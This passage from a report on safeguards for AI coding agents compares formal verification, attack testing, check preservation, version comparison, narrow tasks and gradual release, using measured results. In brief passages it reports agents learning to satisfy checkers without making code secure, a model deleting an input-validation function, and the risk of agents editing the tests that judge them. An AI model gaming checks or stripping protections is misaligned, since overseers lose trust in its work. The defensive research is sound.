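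A correct specification can also miss something users care about. De Moura describes an AI-made version of the compression program zlib in *Lean* (2026). The agent proved that compressing any data under one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data uncompressed would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover compressed files from other programs, including files an attacker has made.

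### Is it enough to prove a small core?

A company can benefit from formal verification without proving its whole codebase correct. It could choose the few properties whose loss would do the most harm and put the code that enforces them into a small core. People would approve the core's specification, and agents could write the proof. Agents could then change the rest of the codebase more freely, as long as that code could not bypass the core.

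seL4 supports this kind of design by isolating programs from each other, so that an attack on an unimportant program can't spread to a critical one. Engineers can even add it to existing systems without being experts in formal methods, as a team at Boeing did. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026).

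In the file-sharing service, one function could control all access to private documents:

```python
def read_document(user, doc_id):
    doc = storage.get(doc_id)
    if user != doc.owner:
        raise Forbidden()
    return doc
```

The property to prove is short: the function returns a document only if `user` owns it. If no other code can reach the storage, `print_document` has to go through this function too, so the agent could not have skipped the ownership check by accident.

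This design has gaps that the proof doesn't cover. Code outside the core might pass in the wrong user, perhaps by supplying the owner's name to make an error go away. To prevent that, the core would also have to handle logins and identify the user itself. The printing code might also keep a copy of Alice's document to save time and later give it to Bob. Preventing that would require keeping each user's data in its own isolated process.

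Closing these gaps makes the core larger, and the company would have to update the core's specification whenever it changed its rules, for example to let support staff print documents. Still, people can review a few short rules far more easily than every change to a million-line codebase. The company would need tests and reviews for everything else, because a service that never shows Alice's documents to Bob can still delete them by mistake.

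## Which safeguards help, and how much?

Code outside a proved core needs other safeguards, and researchers have measured several. Each catches some faults that ordinary tests miss, but also takes extra computing time, rejects some work or raises false alarms.

### Attacking a change before accepting it

One way to find a vulnerability in a change is to attack the changed code. Le and colleagues, whose SusVibes results appeared earlier, built a system called FALCON that does this before the harness accepts a patch:

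1. A model writes five to ten attack scripts for each function or class that the patch changed.
2. A filter discards scripts that fake a result, for example by opening a secret file themselves and then reporting a leak.
3. FALCON runs the remaining scripts in a sandbox and records what the code did, such as the values it returned and the commands it tried to run.
4. A verifier checks each record for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules. One rule, for example, looks for the contents of a planted secret file in the output. A model judges any case that the rules leave open.
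5. If the verifier finds a violation, the coding agent receives the attack, the record and the reason, and tries again. The process allows up to five rounds.

The scripts don't state a correct answer, so the attacker doesn't have to guess one. The judging model sees only the task description and the record of one run, which is easier to judge than whether a piece of code is secure. When Le and colleagues tested this on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short security tasks, GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when judging records of runs and 61% when judging source code.

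They also compared four kinds of feedback on CWEval, with GPT-5.4 Mini writing the code and hidden tests grading it:

| Feedback over five rounds | Rise in programs the checker called secure | Rise in programs that were working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known flaws | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model that reads the code | 16.0 points | none |
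| Attack tests with expected answers written by a model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With the last two, the agent learned to satisfy the checker without making its code more secure.

FALCON's gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where agents work in full codebases. These results are averages over three harnesses:

| Model | Working and secure without FALCON | Working and secure with FALCON | Working solutions still insecure with FALCON |
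|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.4% | 17.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 22.2% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% | 70% |

With FALCON, functionality rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but most working solutions still had the known flaw. In every run, the same model wrote the code, attacked it and judged the unclear cases, so it may have missed the same flaws when attacking the code as when writing it. Le and colleagues did not try another company's model as the attacker on SusVibes.

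Running more attack scripts exposes more flaws but takes computing time. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own CWEval programs, one script per task exposed a violation in 20% of tasks, and about 15 scripts per task exposed one in 40%. On SusVibes, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness wrote about 38 scripts per task.

Some flaws stay hidden however many scripts the attacker writes. The scripts aren't allowed to depend on the clock, so they can't expose a timing leak like the one in Django's login. FALCON's rule for unauthorised access applies only when the task description makes clear who is unauthorised. A request to print documents with wide margins doesn't make that clear, so FALCON could easily overlook the missing ownership check.

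### Keeping existing checks in place

Another safeguard protects a program's existing checks. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that deleted the function `validate_user_input` after a user asked it to simplify the code. A security scanner reported nothing, because the remaining code matched no known type of flaw.

Their system, also called SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, makes a list of "anchors", which are pieces of code that matter for security. It finds them in three ways:

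- by name, such as functions that start with "validate" or "auth";
- by pattern, such as code that raises a permission error;
- by tracing the path from user input to a risky operation, such as opening a file.

It also has fixed rules for certain tasks. A new version must pass the tests, add no serious scanner findings, stay within a size limit and keep the important anchors. If it fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try again, and the old version stays in place if every attempt fails.

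Chen and colleagues compared this system with six alternatives. GPT-5-Nano revised 24 single-file programs of 25 to 392 lines, ten times in each run. Claude Opus 4.5 then looked for security weaknesses that the scanner had missed.

| Safeguard | Runs that ended with more of these weaknesses |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 10.4% |
| The model criticises and rewrites its own code | 10.4% |
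| Scanner | 20.8% |
| Tests | 22.9% |
| Tests and scanner | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 2.1% |

The percentages fit 96 runs per safeguard, which would mean 12 worse runs with no safeguard, 20 with the scanner and 2 with the full system. The drop from 12 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 12 to 20 could be. The total amount of changed code was almost the same with and without the scanner, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a clean scan leads the model to attempt larger rewrites. All these figures also depend on what one model classified as a weakness.

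The main drawback is that the agent finishes less work. With the full system, it completed 77% of the requested revisions, compared with all of them when nothing could reject a change. Without the explanations of earlier failures, it completed 66%.

The system can miss a check with an unusual name or form. An anchor that records only a function's name, inputs and type of output would also stay the same after an edit that made the function approve everything. In the printing example, no check disappears, because `open_document` keeps its ownership check and the vulnerability is in a new function.

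A rule that every route to a document must include a permission check could catch this. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, such a rule blocked an administrator shortcut that bypassed permissions. But somebody has to write the rule and identify the operations it covers.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) takes the earlier idea of using the old version as a test oracle and applies it to security patches. A patch should change the program's behavior on the input that triggers the flaw, but not on inputs the old program handled without crashing.

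For example, an old version of OpenSC, software for smart cards, turned a name into a number and used it as a position in a list without checking whether the list was long enough. The correct patch rejects numbers that are too large. A faulty patch also reversed an earlier condition, so the program rejected every valid name. That patch stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but running both versions with an ordinary name would reveal the mistake.

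DeepDiff uses Claude Opus 4.6 to read both versions and suggest inputs on which they might differ. It discards inputs that crash the old version, runs both versions on the rest, and compares the values that the changed function stores.

Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on 251 wrong and 134 correct patches for memory errors in C and C++ programs. All the patches stopped the original crash. Running the patched programs on the new inputs and checking only for crashes or failed builds exposed 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched programs with the old versions exposed 64%, about 145 more. The choice of inputs also mattered, because small automatic variations on the crashing input exposed only 10%.

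DeepDiff also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Only 29% of these false alarms came from technical limits of the comparison. Developers sometimes change other behaviour on purpose while fixing a flaw, and a comparison can't show whether a change was intended. If 50 of 1,000 patches were wrong, a tool with these rates would flag 32 of them along with 171 correct ones, and somebody would have to examine all 203.

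The success rate may differ for agents' real mistakes, since Sarker and Lahiri made the wrong patches by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a condition. Their data also contain no examples of missing permission checks. The comparison would not help with the printing feature, because the old version had no printing and opening a document works as before.

### Giving an agent a narrower job

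A company can also limit the work it gives an agent. Meta uses a system called RACER for routine cleanup such as removing unused code and simplifying complicated functions. RACER chooses its own tasks from Meta's data on code quality, follows prepared instructions, and edits and tests the code. Automatic checks screen the result, and then a person decides whether to merge it.

Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, measured how much time engineers spent on each kind of change:

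| Kind of change | Engineers' time, compared with an ordinary change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary change by a person | 100% |
| Cleanup by a person | 76% |
| RACER's change, edited by an engineer | 34% |
| RACER's change, merged without edits | 4% |

Engineers merged about 35% of RACER's accepted changes without editing them. RACER produced 15% of the company's cleanup changes, but less than 1% of all changes. Mockus and colleagues estimate that RACER saved about four months of work by several hundred engineers, after subtracting the time spent building and maintaining it. The estimate doesn't include the cost of computing.

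The cleanup seems to have been useful too. The time engineers spent on later changes fell by about 5% more for files RACER had cleaned up than for files people had cleaned up. However, RACER may have chosen files that were easier to improve.

These results show that an agent can find and complete useful work within narrow limits, but not that it could do so safely without review, because a person reviewed every change and the study did not measure defects or security. Review also limited how much RACER could do, because its output could overwhelm reviewers with what Mockus and colleagues call a "wall of diffs".

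Even cleanup can remove a protection, as the earlier example of the line `key = 0` showed.

### Small changes and protected rules

Small changes are easier to read and undo, but the evidence that they are safer is mixed. Large rewrites were the main warning sign in the study of cloud infrastructure repairs described earlier. But in an experiment by Chen and colleagues with GPT-4o, the amount of changed code correlated only weakly with new vulnerabilities (between 0.07 and 0.16). A small change can still create a vulnerability, for example by deleting a two-line ownership check.

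A company can also use write protection to stop an agent from editing the tests and release rules used to judge its work. The release system must then run the protected copy of the tests, not a copy the agent has edited. When the intended behaviour changes, somebody other than the agent has to approve the new tests, which takes time. Write protection also doesn't help if the test needed to catch a fault was never written.

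*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that update themselves. The paper also calls for fixed controls, such as permission lists and required approvals, to enforce the most important rules, because an AI classifier might make mistakes. Its evidence is mathematics and a simulation, so it can't show how much damage write protection prevents in practice.

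Lonkar would also compare each update with a fixed earlier version, so that small declines could not add up unnoticed. This requires new test tasks for every update. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that an update has not lowered the agent's average score by more than t. If the test shows no change, the general-purpose statistical bound that Lonkar uses gives:

exp(−nt²/2) = 0.05.

For t = 0.02, or two percentage points, n is about 15,000 tasks. Other statistical methods may need fewer, but every update would still require another round of testing.

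### Releasing a change gradually

In a gradual release, a small share of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) and similar work call this a canary release. The paper also describes feature flags, which let a company switch a feature on or off separately from installing its code. If something goes wrong, the company can turn off the feature or roll back to the old version.

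Suppose the file-sharing service gives the printing feature to 1% of its million users, and they print 10,000 documents on the first day. If one print job in a hundred crashes, the company sees about 100 crashes and turns the feature off before the other 99% of users get it.

Without the ownership check, all 10,000 jobs succeed. If Bob is among the 1% of users with the new feature and prints Alice's document by changing the document number in the web address, the company sees one more successful print job. Limiting the release to 1% of users also doesn't limit the leak to 1% of documents, because Bob can print Alice's document even if she doesn't have the feature.

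The usual measurements would not reveal this leak. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new versions of an agent to 1–5% of users while watching figures such as customer satisfaction and error rates, which a silent leak might not affect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends rolling back automatically when an alert detects leaked data. But to detect this leak, the alert would have to apply the rule about who may print each document, which the new code failed to do.

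Gradual release can also miss crashes if the faulty code doesn't run during the trial. Google began releasing a new feature region by region on 29 May 2025, but the faulty part ran, and caused an outage, only after a policy change on 12 June (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google had an emergency switch for this part of the system but had not put the new code behind a feature flag.

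Coding agents can make the same omission. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that improve recommendation systems, and one of the failures it lists is a correct change that becomes active without a guard to keep it off by default. The release process can also fail. In a report on another incident, Google Cloud says it had not enforced the safety checks that normally make a release gradual.

### What rollback cannot undo

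Rollback restores the software, but it can't recall data that has already leaked. For example, in February 2017 a Google security researcher noticed that some pages delivered by Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other businesses, contained fragments of other customers' private data. People had written the code, and Cloudflare's engineers had spent hours checking a new parser, the part that reads web pages, for security problems.

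According to Cloudflare (2017), adding the new parser, which had no fault itself, changed how the servers handled memory and activated a bug that had been harmless in the old parser for years. At the worst point, about one request in 3.3 million could leak data. At that rate, a trial of a million requests would have had only a 26% chance of triggering the leak.

Cloudflare turned off the main cause 47 minutes after receiving the details. One affected feature was so old that it had no off switch, and the complete fix took almost seven hours. But the leak had begun in September, and Cloudflare later estimated that it had occurred 1,242,071 times. Search engines had saved leaked data from 770 web addresses. They deleted those copies with Cloudflare's help, but a company can't delete copies it doesn't know about. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug.

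### Do the safeguards fail independently?

Several safeguards can miss the same fault for the same reason. For example, if nobody wrote down who may print a document, the test suite won't check for unauthorised printing, and FALCON may not recognise it as a flaw. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS will find all the old checks in place, DeepDiff will have no earlier printing feature to compare, and a gradual release will show only successful print jobs. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates would greatly underestimate the chance that this flaw gets through. A separate verifier or a proved core could stop it, but only if somebody supplied the rule about who may print.

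Safeguards may fail more independently on memory errors because they detect different signs. An attack script might cause a crash, a comparison might reveal changed behaviour, and a gradual release might expose the code to inputs nobody had tried. But each research team tested its own safeguard on different faults, so we can't calculate a combined miss rate from their results.

The few measured combinations suggest that a second safeguard helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence. Le and colleagues used several security checkers to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then measured how often its code was both working and secure:

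| Security checker used in training | Working and secure code |
|---|---|
| Code scanner | 57.1% |
| Model trained to score code security | 54.5% |
| Scanner and scoring model | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 68.7% |
| FALCON and scanner | 70.9% |
| FALCON and scoring model | 77.3% |

The scanner and the scoring model both examine code without running it, and combining them brought no improvement, whereas adding either one to FALCON did. The experiment used these combinations for training on short tasks, so they might perform differently as checks before a release.

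The results also depend on whether one objection is enough to stop a change. When Sarker and Lahiri used only the model that reads both versions, it flagged 79% of the wrong patches and 19% of the correct ones. Requiring a real run to confirm the difference lowered these figures to 64% and 18%, so the second check removed many correct warnings but few false ones.

If a company instead blocks every change that any safeguard flags, it will catch more faults but also block more good changes. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 18% of good changes would together flag 45% of them.

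Measuring the combined effect properly would require running all the safeguards on the same faulty changes and counting the faults that none of them caught. The test would need to include faults like the printing vulnerability, which break a rule that nobody gave to the agent or the safeguards.
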